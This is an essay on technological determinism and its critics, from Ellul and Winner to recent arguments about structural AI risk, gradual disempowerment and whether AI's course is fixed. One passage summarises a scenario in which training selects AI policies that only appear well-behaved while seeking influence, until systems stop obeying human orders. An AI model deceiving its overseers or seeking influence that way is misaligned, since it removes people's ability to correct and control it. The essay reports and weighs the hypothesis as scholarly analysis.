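# Technological determinism, its critics, and the claim that AI escapes human direction

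## Background: technological determinism and structural AI risk

Technological determinism is the family of views that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. A closely related thesis, autonomous technology, is that human purposes no longer direct technology as a whole. Social theorists debated both for much of the twentieth century, and the debate has resumed about artificial intelligence (AI).

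Much of the debate concerns how to describe the same events. In the sentence "AI will take over decisions", the technology acts and people are at most bystanders. Saying instead that "these firms and governments are handing decisions over" attributes the action to people, who can be asked for their reasons and might have acted otherwise.

In early 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's brittle vision system, but the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), engineers had switched off that brake because they feared an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. The crash can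 therefore be explained by the car's failure to brake, the engineers' decision to disable the brake, or the career and market incentives behind that decision. These explanations are compatible, and the dispute is over which explains the most. It is harder to settle when an outcome depends on thousands of decisions in different firms and countries.

### From Ellul to the constructivists

Accounts of technological determinism usually start with Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and historian of law who published *La Technique* in 1954. He used "technique" to mean all methods chosen for efficiency, in organisation and conduct as well as machinery, and argued that it had come to grow by its own rules. The American political theorist Langdon Winner took up the theme in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). *Technological Determinism*, a set of course notes from the University of Missouri–St. Louis,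 summarises his argument that people may control individual developments, but nobody controls innovation as a whole, and societies adapt to consequences that nobody intended.

Meanwhile, the new field of science and technology studies (STS) was forming. It draws on sociology, history and anthropology to study how scientific knowledge and technical artefacts come about and what effects they have. In the 1980s many of its scholars took up social constructivism, which explains a technology's form by the groups that interpreted, contested and settled it. A 1984 article by Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker set much of the research programme. If rival groups fought over a design before one version won, the design did not simply develop according to its own internal logic.

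Technological determinism lost that argument among scholars, or at least went out of fashion. Winner observed in 2001 that much scholarship had gone into discrediting it, and that talk of inevitability was no longer academically stylish (recounted in Garlock, *Contemporary Approaches for the Study of Technology and Society*). Part of the objection was political, since citizens have nothing to deliberate about if a technology is coming whatever anyone does. Dotson (2015) described determinism's antidemocratic slant as well recognised in the field. The view survived in popular culture, as Sally Wyatt discusses in her chapter *Technological Determinism is Dead; Long Live Technological Determinism*. Few scholars now claim the label, which critics apply to other people.

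### Accidents, misuse and structure

The AI arguments developed in a different literature, among political scientists, philosophers and AI safety researchers. When Zwetsloot and Dafoe, both political scientists, wrote their essay in February 2019, analysts mostly divided the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant that someone used a system unethically, for instance to fake a voice in a phishing attack. An accident meant that a system behaved in a way its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that these categories cover only the person who misused the system or the system that malfunctioned, which is the last step in an often much longer causal chain.

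Their example is the First World War. On one prominent reading, the interlocking timetables of the European railways forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, which contributed to a war that many of them entered defensively. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. If this reading is right, the railways contributed to a catastrophe even though they worked as intended and nobody misused them.

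Structural AI risk arises from incentives and relations among actors, rather than from one actor's malice or one system's malfunction. Zwetsloot and Dafoe test for it by asking what would have happened if one person had behaved differently, for example if a malicious user had been deterred or a careless engineer had been careful. In cases of misuse and accident, the harm would have been much less likely, but in structural cases the risk would have been about the same, because someone else in the same position would have done much the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

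AI can change the situations in which people make decisions. If better data processing let one state find another's hidden missiles and submarines, the second state could no longer count on striking back after an attack, and in a crisis even a defensive government would feel pressure to escalate first. The resulting war might be fought without any AI systems. Existing situations also shape AI, as the pressure on Uber's engineers did. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who expected his country to pursue autonomous weapons only if adversaries did so and gained an advantage from operating "at machine speed".

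None of this commits them to fatalism. They propose changing the structure through domestic regulation and liability, and through shared international norms and institutions. They cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol as cases where rival states held off a technology's bad effects, at least for a while.

Later writers have disagreed about what "structural risk" is. Clarke and Whittlestone's *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats it primarily as a perspective, which can also be applied to accidents and misuse. On that reading, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but one can ask how much incentives contribute to a given risk. Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024) instead treats structural risks as a class and divides them into prior structural causes, prior causes in the AI systems, and harmful feedback loops.

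The perspective reading seems safer, since the Uber crash fits under every heading. A commenter on Clarke and Whittlestone's post argued that the Uber engineers must have realised that disabling the brake would make the car less safe, and that they had put looking good above safety, perhaps telling themselves that they had no choice. People can use an explanation based on incentives as that excuse. The person who replied largely conceded the point and argued only that malice, incompetence and incentives are often all involved when things go wrong.

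### Two ways of losing influence by increments

A month after Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described in *What failure looks like* (2019) how people could lose control of the future without the stereotypical sudden machine coup. He assumed that people had failed to solve "intent alignment", the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want.

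Part I of the story is about measurement. Trial and error works well for goals that can be measured over a short time, and badly for others. It can show which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether a vote for Alice would help bring about the society Bob wants. Machine learning widens the gap between these two kinds of goal, because it can search an enormous number of strategies for any goal that can be scored. People will therefore give their systems proxies, such as profit for value to consumers, or reported crime for actual crime. Under hard enough optimisation, the proxies stop being good measures of the original goals. For example, a police force can lower its complaint figures by suppressing complaints.

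For a time people notice this and repair the proxies. Then the repairs become too complicated for people to work out unaided, and they hand those over too, to systems that also pursue measurable goals. Some states may slow down, but Christiano expects them to fall behind economically and militarily. Because people really do get richer for a while, educated observers will disagree about whether anything has gone wrong, and there may be no single moment when a consensus forms that it has.

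Part II adds AI systems with aims of their own. Training searches through many policies (learned rules for choosing actions) and keeps those that score well. A policy that seeks influence would also score well, because performing well is a way to gain influence. Testing for good behaviour may therefore select for policies that only appear to behave well. Christiano says he does not know how often influence-seeking policies would arise. They might be common, since many different goals would lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is very specific. But training changes policies gradually, and it may reach ones that do roughly the right thing before they are sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. If influence-seeking systems did become entrenched, a war or a serious cyberattack could set off a cascade of automation failures from which people could not recover. In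 a less dramatic version, military leaders issue an order and find that no system obeys it.

The two parts need different assumptions. Part I requires only powerful optimisation and institutions that reward measurable results. Clarke and Whittlestone count it among the risks with structural causes, because competent people who mean no harm hand over control to stay competitive. Part II treats the AI systems themselves as agents of a sort, and it depends on a claim about what training produces.

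*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) draws on the study of complex systems to examine existential risks, which threaten human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, calls the familiar account the decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt, large-scale catastrophe. In the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and interact over time, making economic, political and military systems less resilient until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

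She illustrates it with a thought experiment set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By 2040, deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, and automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, and governments busy with crises at home cannot coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

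The figures are assumptions, and the scenario shows at most that such a sequence is internally consistent. One objection is that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the present world is tightly connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example. The pandemic is evidence that harms can spread quickly around the world, but it is weaker evidence that they would be irreversible, since the world economy recovered. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She agrees that the complexity is real, but treats it as a reason for monitoring and asks for simulations to test and refine the hypothesis.

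### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation. This could happen without the crash that ends Kasirzadeh's path. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the hypothesis. A version for a machine-learning conference, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, followed the same year.

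Kulveit and colleagues begin with why institutions serve people at all. They call a system, whether an economy, a state or an AI, aligned to the degree that it satisfies what humans want. They consider present institutions fairly aligned, for two reasons. People steer institutions explicitly by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also cannot run without people, so whoever runs them has reason to keep people fed, educated and willing. They think this dependence accounts for most of the alignment, and that it is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen institutions run without people.

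Labour has received about 60 per cent of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, so the economy consists largely of people producing things for other people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks. AI that can do nearly all cognitive work would leave them few other tasks to move to. Wages would shrink as a share of income, and people would lose much of the spending through which they influence what firms make. Firms that delegate to AI would outcompete firms that insist on close human oversight. The expectation of automation alone speeds up the process, because people who foresee the automation of a skill stop investing in it, which gives employers more reason to automate.

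Kulveit and colleagues follow the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers' dependence on their subjects for labour, revenue and military service drove the growth of more inclusive institutions. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders, and a government that badly mistreats the people it recruits them from risks being overthrown. A state that taxed AI profits and automated its security forces would be free of both constraints. It could continue to hold elections even as citizens lost the means to enforce the results.

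People matter to culture as audiences and as the carriers of every idea that spreads. A creed that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them, which roughly limited how harmful a creed could be. That limit weakens once AI systems can produce, select and pass on cultural material among themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give one small example, which they grant did little actual harm. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat produced a volatile, sometimes hostile persona that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the texts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then elicit similar behaviour from Llama 3.1 405B, a model from another company.

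One would expect the three domains to correct one another, with the state regulating the market and public opinion restraining the state. The authors give three reasons for doubt:

- Influence between domains can work against people as easily as for them. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both policy and attitudes.
- A repair in one domain can move the burden to another. If a government taxes AI firms and pays every citizen an income, people can eat, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on them.
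- The same incentives to replace people operate in all three domains at once, so there may be no healthy domain from which to repair the others.

Human disempowerment can be relative or, more severely, absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than ever, but have less and less influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they cannot meet their basic needs because AI-run enterprises outbid them for land, energy and materials.

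The closest thing to a test of the argument is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar revenue and can be less attentive to its citizens. Such states support the direction of the argument but not the size of the effect it predicts, because even they have so far relied on human officials and soldiers. The rest of the argument is a chain of mechanisms that starts from AI able to substitute for people almost everywhere, which Kulveit and colleagues present as a possibility.

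They are less guarded about competition. They write that "those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not," a claim that could appear in a determinist tract. They also cite a 2015 article on technological determinism by Dafoe, who also helped introduce the structural perspective, for the idea that economic and military competition constrains large-scale outcomes even where each actor is free, for a time, to make uncompetitive choices. Yet they say intervention is still possible and propose measures ranging from taxes on AI revenue to new democratic procedures, while admitting that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

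Structural accounts of AI risk involve many contributors and no single responsible party, so they are easy to read as blaming the technology itself. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and multi-agent, with no single actor or defining event. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues remain technologically deterministic and show societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. STS scholars made much the same criticisms of the older theses, and also objected that "technology" is an abstraction and cannot do anything. But the AI arguments name competing firms, states that need taxes, and officials who delegate, and some of the systems they describe can act without step-by-step instruction.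 It is therefore an open question which criticisms of Ellul and Winner also apply to these arguments.

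## What Ellul and Winner meant by autonomous technology

In *The Technological Society*, Ellul (1954) used "technique" to mean any rational method with "absolute efficiency" for a given stage of development. This includes filing systems, propaganda campaigns and athletes' training plans, whereas people who complain that technology is out of control usually have machines in mind. Machines came first, but by the 1950s Ellul thought they were only a small part of technique.

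Ellul also thought that modern technique had almost nothing in common with technique before the eighteenth century. Earlier peoples chose their tools for many reasons besides efficiency, and a person could refuse to use them. A Roman who wanted to live as a hermit could leave. According to Ellul, modern technique has five characteristics that remove this freedom: automatism, self-augmentation, monism, universalism and autonomy. His discussion of how techniques necessarily link together completes his account of self-augmentation and monism.

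### Why the choice appears already made

Automatism concerns the choice between methods. When engineers have measured two methods and found that one gives better results, Ellul compares choosing between them to saying whether 3 or 4 is larger. In his view, the person who adopts the better method is only reading off a result, and "a machine could effect the same operation." He also says that once surgeons can perform an operation that used to be impossible, performing it is no longer a matter of choice.

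Ellul argues that people must rank methods by efficiency because those who don't will lose to those who do. He credits Lenin with turning politics from an art of finesse and luck into a method that even a mediocre politician could use to get decent results. Opponents then had to find a method of their own or spend far greater resources. Someone who keeps to traditional or moral means will be defeated, and someone who adopts the technical means wins but gives up the freedom to do otherwise.

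This is persuasive where rivals agree on what counts as success and defeat does serious harm, as in war. It is weaker elsewhere, because people can rank methods by measurement only after they have decided what to measure. Ellul mentions industrialists who concentrated their plants and later dispersed them, and others who accepted lower output per worker in return for steadier production. He says they had merely found the old method less efficient "from another point of view." But if efficiency can be judged from any point of view, no decision could count as evidence against automatism.

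Ellul also reports that capitalists bought up patents to suppress them, and sometimes bought working machines to destroy them. He took this as a sign that automatism would crush capitalism, which was holding technique back, though it seems to count against automatism. A writer he cites said that technical progress met no such obstacle in the Soviet Union, which capitalism has since outlived.

### How techniques multiply, combine and spread

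Self-augmentation means that technique grows almost without anyone's decisive intervention. In Ellul's account, thousands of people make small improvements, through factory suggestion boxes for example, until the conditions for a larger advance are in place and almost any competent person could make it. He notes that in 1939 atomic researchers in Germany, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United States and France had reached nearly the same point. His reasoning resembles Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for structural risk, which is whether replacing one person would leave the outcome much the same.

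Ellul states two laws of self-augmentation. The first is that technical progress within a civilisation is irreversible unless the whole society collapses. The second is that it tends to grow geometrically, because each new technique can combine with all the existing ones. Ten techniques make 45 possible pairs, and twenty make 190. Ellul does not show that useful combinations grow nearly as fast as possible ones. He is more convincing on how techniques cause problems that lead to further techniques. Households installed waste-disposal units in their sinks, the waste polluted the rivers, and engineers then had to find ways to put oxygen back into the water.

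Ellul's main example of linkage is the textile industry. The flying shuttle of 1733 raised the demand for yarn, which James Hargreaves met with the spinning jenny. The jenny produced more yarn than weavers could use, so Edmund Cartwright built a mechanical loom. Ellul extends the chain beyond machinery. Factories needed finance and transport, and they drew crowds into cities, which needed planning and cheap amusement. The state developed administrative and police techniques to coordinate all this, and then propaganda to make people cooperate willingly.

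Monism is the claim that these techniques form a single whole, so nobody can keep the good parts and discard the bad. Ellul's most developed example is the police. Everyone welcomes better methods of catching criminals, but to be sure of catching them, the police must know what everybody is doing, so they extend the methods to the whole population. In 1951 the Paris prefect of police described files on anyone the police had ever suspected, even where no legal proceedings had followed. Ellul thought that perfecting police methods would lead to discreet surveillance of every citizen, whatever party was in power.

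Ellul rejects the common reply that a technique is neutral and only its use is good or bad, for the same reason. He argues that a technique is already a way of using something, and that there is one efficient way. A driver can murder someone with a car, but that doesn't change how cars affect a society when people drive them properly.

Ellul uses "universalism" to mean, first, that technique spreads over the whole world. The French, for example, had to build a port at Lavera to international specifications for channel depth, docks and reservoirs so that it could receive modern oil tankers of more than 30,000 tons. Ferrying the oil ashore in small boats had added about three dollars to the cost of every ton. Second, he means that technique spreads into every part of life, including rest, reproduction and decision-making, for which the military had developed operational research.

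Autonomy is the most ambitious of the five. Ellul claims that politics, economics and morality no longer direct technique, though physical and biological laws still constrain it. He starts with Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who founded scientific management. Taylor treated a factory as a closed organism whose efficiency could be improved without asking what it made or why. Ellul thinks whole societies now work this way. He says that when a technique does not quite fit people's purpose, they usually change the purpose.

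### Freedom in the American foreword

Ellul answered the charge of fatalism in a foreword to the American edition, dated January 1964. He wrote that he was describing large groups and major trends, and that the acts of individuals are not visible at that level. He did not deny that individuals have some freedom. He also thought people in earlier societies had been no freer, because taboos and rites had bound them just as firmly.

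Ellul explained that the book's forecast is conditional. If people give up their responsibility for values and care only about adapting successfully to a technological civilisation, everything will happen as he describes, and the pressures on them "will be transformed into inevitabilities." He called this outcome probable and listed three things that could upset it: a general war, a growing number of people who saw the threat and decided to assert their freedom, or an intervention by God. He offered no solution because he could see none in existing facts. He held that freedom consists in overcoming necessity and that the first step is to recognise it, and he described the book as "a call to the sleeper to awake."

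This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the book. Ellul opens the closing chapter of *The Technological Society* (1964) by declaring it vanity to pretend that the technical world "can be checked or guided." The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* calls it unjust and superficial to describe him as a doomsayer, given his other writings and his spiritual commitments. The conditional reading seems fairer, since Ellul himself insisted on it, but it is difficult to reconcile with his account of the state. He says elsewhere in the book that when a state intervenes in a technical field for moral or theoretical reasons, the effect is negative or nil, and that when it intervenes effectively, it is applying a political technique. A law meant to restrain a technology would therefore either fail or count as more technique. Ellul admitted that he did not know what successful resistance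 would look like, a pessimism that the philosopher Andrew Feenberg later criticised.

### Winner's drift and sleepwalking

In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) examined the idea, which he borrowed from Ellul. He admitted that it is "patently bizarre" on the surface, but wanted to know why so many sensible people had believed it. He also recognised that it can serve as an excuse, as when Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, partly blamed runaway technology for the regime's crimes. Seymour Melman, a critic of American military spending, objected that men may be captives, "but only of other men." Winner agreed that such objections make a great deal of sense, but thought that the usual ways of discussing politics and technology left out important questions.

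One of his answers is drift, in which many technologies, each developed for narrow reasons, interact in ways that no person or institution foresaw. No law of history determines where they lead. For example, Aristotle Onassis decided to build a fleet of supertankers, and other people decided how to design and crew them. When a badly built tanker breaks up and covers a beach in oil, the wreck is the result of decades of such decisions, and most of the people affected cannot remember being consulted about them.

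This kind of uncertainty is very old, and Winner quotes the Athenian statesman Solon on the danger of beginning anything. Winner adds that modern societies count on it. He calls unintended consequences "not not intended" because the people who plan an innovation seldom try to prevent them. For example, anybody could have predicted and limited the rising noise of cities. But people value new technology partly because it does more than its makers planned, so they accept the bad surprises for the sake of the good ones and call the overall result progress. Winner calls this "a voluntary determinism."

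Drift also causes trouble for democracies that rely on interest groups, because people organise to defend interests they know are at risk. With a new technology, they often find out only after the harm is done, when they can do little more than ask for compensation.

Winner calls the readiness to let all this happen technological somnambulism, or sleepwalking. People enter new arrangements without asking what it will mean to live with them. He remarks that children had been watching television for almost thirty years before social scientists treated its effects on them as a legitimate problem.

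### Imperatives, reversed ends and lost agency

Winner uses the technological imperative to explain why one innovation so often commits people to others, which drift does not explain. A technology works only if its surroundings meet certain conditions, so people who want its results must rearrange the surroundings to meet them. A society that adopts the car needs factories, repair shops, fuel supplies and highways, and in time people who need to get around need access to a car or an equivalent. Some of the new requirements are economic, such as the need for donor hearts, which were not in short supply until surgeons could transplant them.

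Winner recognises this as what Ellul called monism and the linking of techniques, but he describes it as practical reasoning that follows an original choice, with no "occult force" behind it. He compares it to having a child, which commits parents to a long series of further actions. The commitment can feel moral. Once people depend on electricity for basic activities, for example, anyone who opposes building enough power stations looks malicious or mad.

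In reverse adaptation, people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. An organisation that runs a large technical system may look for purposes the system can serve, or persuade the public to want what it produces. Ellul had given an example, taken from the historian Siegfried Giedion. Mechanised bakeries handled living dough badly, so their owners tried to change the bread to suit the machines, and success finally depended on altering the public's taste. Highways and petrol stations, by contrast, still serve the original purpose of travel.

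Complexity weakens control in another way, which Winner calls the loss of agency. A large system has more parts and connections than any one person can follow. Its users know how to operate it and its specialists understand their own components, but the concepts a specialist uses to build a component are little help in understanding what the whole system does to a community. Everyone may do their job competently while no one directs the system or can answer for its results.

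Winner therefore keeps much of Ellul's account. He defends the broad definition of technique as close to what English speakers now mean by "technology," though he has doubts about "absolute efficiency." He also agrees that important changes happen without anyone choosing them. But he rejects the idea of a lawlike process heading for an inevitable conclusion, and he grants that people choose some technological changes. In his account, technology is out of control when an actual process in the world coincides with people's disposition to let it run.

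Part of the trouble lies in that disposition, so Winner can suggest a remedy. He asks people to think of technology as a form of legislation, because a power grid or a road network, like a law, sets rules they must live by. He argues that those who will live with a system should help plan it. He favours systems that non-experts can understand, that can be changed later, and that create little dependence.

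Winner's most unusual proposal is "epistemological Luddism", named after the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. A group would disconnect a technology for a time, without destroying it, to learn what had come to depend on it and whether they wanted it back. This seems workable for a household and its television. It would be much harder for a city and its electricity, where dependence is greatest and the knowledge would be most useful.

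### The snowmobile in Lapland

Winner's best-documented case comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Lapps, reindeer herders in the Sevettijärvi region of Finland. In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought a snowmobile there for fishing trips. The herders soon saw that it would be faster than skis and sledges and adopted it for that reason.

Snowmobiles let the herders complete the annual roundup in a single operation, so they gave up the winter herding that had kept people and animals in close contact. The reindeer went wild, and then only an organised group on snowmobiles could corral them. The number of calves fell sharply, possibly because the chases strained pregnant females. Snowmobiles also cost money to buy and run. Many families had to sell their animals, and some herders became wage labourers or, for the first time in Skolt society, unemployed. Others did well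 and bought washing machines and telephones. A highly egalitarian community very quickly became a hierarchical one. Winner cared greatly about these later effects on people, and he eventually attacked social constructivists for neglecting them.

In a case like this, it is easy to confuse three claims: nobody intended the result, nobody can now change it, and technology itself caused it.

The Skolts wanted faster herding, and there is good evidence that nobody set out to divide them into winners and losers. Ellul's example of police surveillance is less clear. He says that no "perverse decision" by a party or government lies behind its spread, but officials in Paris deliberately compiled the files on suspects, even if none of them was aiming at the society he feared.

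People may still have been able to change the result. A single Skolt family that went back to skis would have faced reindeer too wild to herd in the old way, but the community as a whole might have pooled its machines or agreed on gentler roundups. Nobody in Winner's account tries this, so we can't tell from it whether it would have worked. Ellul argues more generally that every repair is a new technique with harmful side effects of its own. If he is right, people will always have technical problems, but they may still be able to choose which ones.

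The claim that technology itself was the cause is the hardest to assess. Pelto found strong evidence that the snowmobile had changed work and households extensively, but he also found that differences between individuals affected who prospered. He concluded that neither "techno-economic determinism" nor "cultural causation" was an adequate explanation. The speed of the machines explains much of why the reindeer went wild, but some families lost their animals partly because of the price of a snowmobile, which each family had to raise in cash.

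Ellul faced a similar question about Brazil, where planters cleared forests to grow sugar cane and erosion then ruined the soil. The Brazilian writer Josué de Castro blamed capitalism and colonialism for the hunger that followed. Ellul agreed where a single commercial crop had replaced mixed farming. But he blamed technique where farmers had brought new land under cultivation, because any engineer, agronomist or economist of a century earlier would have called that a great advance. This is a reason to blame what those experts believed, though, and they could have believed something else.

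## Kinds of technological determinism and the claim that AI's course is fixed

Critics have used "technological determinism" for several different claims. In 1990 the political scientist Bruce Bimber tried to clarify the term by separating nomological, normative and unintended-consequences accounts.

In a nomological account, the present state of technology and the laws of nature leave society only one possible future, whatever people want. In a normative account, people have let efficiency and productivity crowd out the political and ethical standards they might have used to direct technology. In an unintended-consequences account, technology has effects that even careful people fail to foresee, so nobody fully controls what happens.

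Bimber argued that only nomological accounts should be called technological determinism. He thought a view was determinist only if the outcome follows from earlier conditions and laws whatever people decide, and technological only if machines or other artefacts cause that outcome. A society that prizes efficiency could come to prize something else, so a normative account is about a society's values. Tax laws and wars also have unforeseen effects, and an outcome can be unforeseen without being inevitable.

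Winner is not a determinist by this standard, because the drift he describes comes from unintended consequences and the sleepwalking from norms. Ellul is harder to place. His comparison of technical choice to seeing whether 3 or 4 is larger sounds nomological, but his "technique" covers far more than machines, and in his foreword to the American edition he makes the outcome depend on what people value. Even Karl Marx does not qualify as a determinist. He wrote that the hand-mill gives you a society with a feudal lord and the steam-mill one with an industrial capitalist, a line the economist Robert Heilbroner quoted at the start of his essay *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). But Bimber argued that in Marx's wider theory human economic drives push technology forward, so technology is not the first cause.

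Wyatt sorted determinism by who uses it and for what:

- Justificatory determinism is an excuse or a sales pitch, as when an employer says that new machines make job cuts unavoidable.
- Descriptive determinism is the work of scholars who record other people's determinism without accepting it as an explanation.
- Methodological determinism is a research habit. The historian starts from the technology available to a society and sees how much it explains.
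- Normative determinism, much as in Bimber, is the view that technology has grown too large and complex for political control.

The historians Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx drew a different distinction in 1994, between hard determinism, in which technology itself has the power to bring about social change, and soft determinism, in which it is one influence among economic, political and cultural ones. Paragas and Lin (2016), in *Organizing and reframing technological determinism*, quote a common definition of hard determinism that makes technology the "sufficient or necessary condition" for social change. A necessary condition is very different from a sufficient one. Nineteenth-century commuters could not have lived in distant suburbs without railways, but somebody still had to build the suburbs. Soft determinism is such a modest claim that few historians would deny it.

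Dafoe, in *On Technological Determinism* (2015), tried to make the term useful again. He applied it to claims that put more weight than their rivals do on technology's tendency to develop autonomously and to shape society, so a claim can be more or less determinist. He also suggested that determinists and constructivists can both be right at different scales. Choices that look open within one firm may matter little across whole societies over long periods, which he explained by economic and military competition.

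Dafoe also checked how scholars used the term by reviewing 60 articles, the 20 that Google Scholar ranked highest for "technological determinism" in each of three leading journals. He describes the term as mainly a critic's term, which scholars use to dismiss certain theoretical and empirical claims. The journals belong to the field that had spent decades arguing against determinism, so his finding is evidence of the term's reputation there but little evidence of whether the claims are false.

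### Mechanize and the tech tree

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims at "the full automation of the economy", defend something very like hard determinism in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have, to a first approximation, already fixed the course of civilisation, and that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses now. They compare this course to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can only delay the water.

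They start from the fact that inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could make a telescope until somebody had learned to grind lenses. They call this structure of dependencies a tech tree, a term from strategy games, and say that people discover it rather than design it.

The essay's first evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered how to smelt aluminium by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. The essay also cites GPT-4, which OpenAI trained two years after the necessary computing power became available around 2020.

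The other evidence is that isolated civilisations converged. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from the Spanish for more than 10,000 years. Yet both peoples had irrigated agriculture, cities on rectangular grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, much as vertebrates and octopuses separately evolved eyes that work like cameras.

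The obvious counterexamples are technologies that people have held back. The United States nearly stopped building nuclear power stations, but the paper argues that this was easy because coal, oil and gas would do the same job at a similar price. It considers nuclear weapons a better test, because nothing else can replace them, and many countries built them despite efforts at control. It concedes that human cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample", but argues that it is too early to learn much from it, because cloning has been feasible for only about one generation and would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage.

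This narrows their original claim. They say that attempts to prevent a technology's development will fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, although "delaying or regulating its use may be possible."

The essay, which ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs at Mechanize, then applies the claim to AI. It argues that a vacuum cleaner still needs a person in the room, whereas a factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. It extends this reasoning to virtually every job and adds that a country that refused AI would fall far behind. It concludes that the automation of virtually all human work is inevitable and will be good, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to do so.

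In Wyatt's terms this is justificatory determinism, since it excuses the company's business and helps it recruit. That is a reason to read the essay warily, but it does not refute the argument. In Bimber's terms, the claim that only one future is possible is nomological, yet Mechanize bases it on economic incentives as well as physics. Those incentives depend on property law, taxes and rivalry between states, which people made. If Marx's economic drives keep him out of Bimber's category, the same reasoning may keep Mechanize out too.

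### Does the evidence support a fixed course?

Simultaneous invention is good evidence that no single inventor was indispensable. If Bell had never worked on the telephone, Americans would still have had telephones. But Bell and Gray used the same patent office, and Hall and Héroult both worked in industrial countries with similar knowledge of chemistry and a market for cheap metal. Because the institutions were nearly the same in each case, these examples can't show what a society with different institutions would have invented.

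The comparison between Spain and Mexico does vary the institutions, but its result is less clear. In the reply *Technocalvinism*, Drago, a co-founder of the company Workshop Labs, points out that Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. The Maya built raised, paved roads, one more than sixty miles long, but had no carts to run on them. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago is unconvinced, because people could have pushed handcarts, and the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. Even if the historians are right, the wheel shows that people can have an invention for centuries without using it for its most obvious purpose.

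The claim about order also has a problem, because Europeans had carts and iron tools long before they adopted a zero, while Mesoamericans had a zero without either. Any two societies will always match if they are described loosely enough, and "monumental stone architecture" is a very loose description.

Drago also says the position is unfalsifiable. If people fail to develop a technology, a defender can say that its advantages were not decisive, and if they develop it late, that they only delayed it. This charge seems a little too strong, because one could test the claim by judging whether a technology offers a "quick and overwhelming advantage" before knowing whether people will adopt it. Barnett and colleagues don't do this. They explain away nuclear power and cloning after the fact, and in all their other historical cases (the printing press, British machinery and strong encryption), governments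 tried to restrict a technology and failed.

Drago's more damaging example is renewable energy. Solar and wind power once cost far more than coal, but governments subsidised them and investors backed them for years before they became competitive. Renewables did spread because they became cheap, as Mechanize could reply, but they became cheap partly because people had decided to pay for them when they were expensive. Incentives are therefore partly a result of policy. Drago makes the same point about AI, which owes a good deal to Google's decision to publish its research on the transformer (the design behind current language models) and to donors who funded OpenAI as a non-profit without expecting a return.

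Individuals sometimes matter more than the stream metaphor suggests. In September 1983 Soviet early-warning equipment reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A different officer might have helped start a nuclear war. The incident shows that a catastrophe could stop technology, not that anyone can steer it, and Ellul had already made an exception for the collapse of a whole society.

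One reply, *Water Above the Ocean*, accepts much of the determinist case. It argues that the way a society produces things explains much of its character. Rice farmers, for example, need shared irrigation and must agree when to drain their fields, while wheat suits separate family farms. The writer sees this as a reason to worry about AI, because a government that no longer needs its citizens' labour has less reason to treat them well. Kulveit and colleagues have the same fear. This kind of determinism does not support Mechanize's optimistic forecast.

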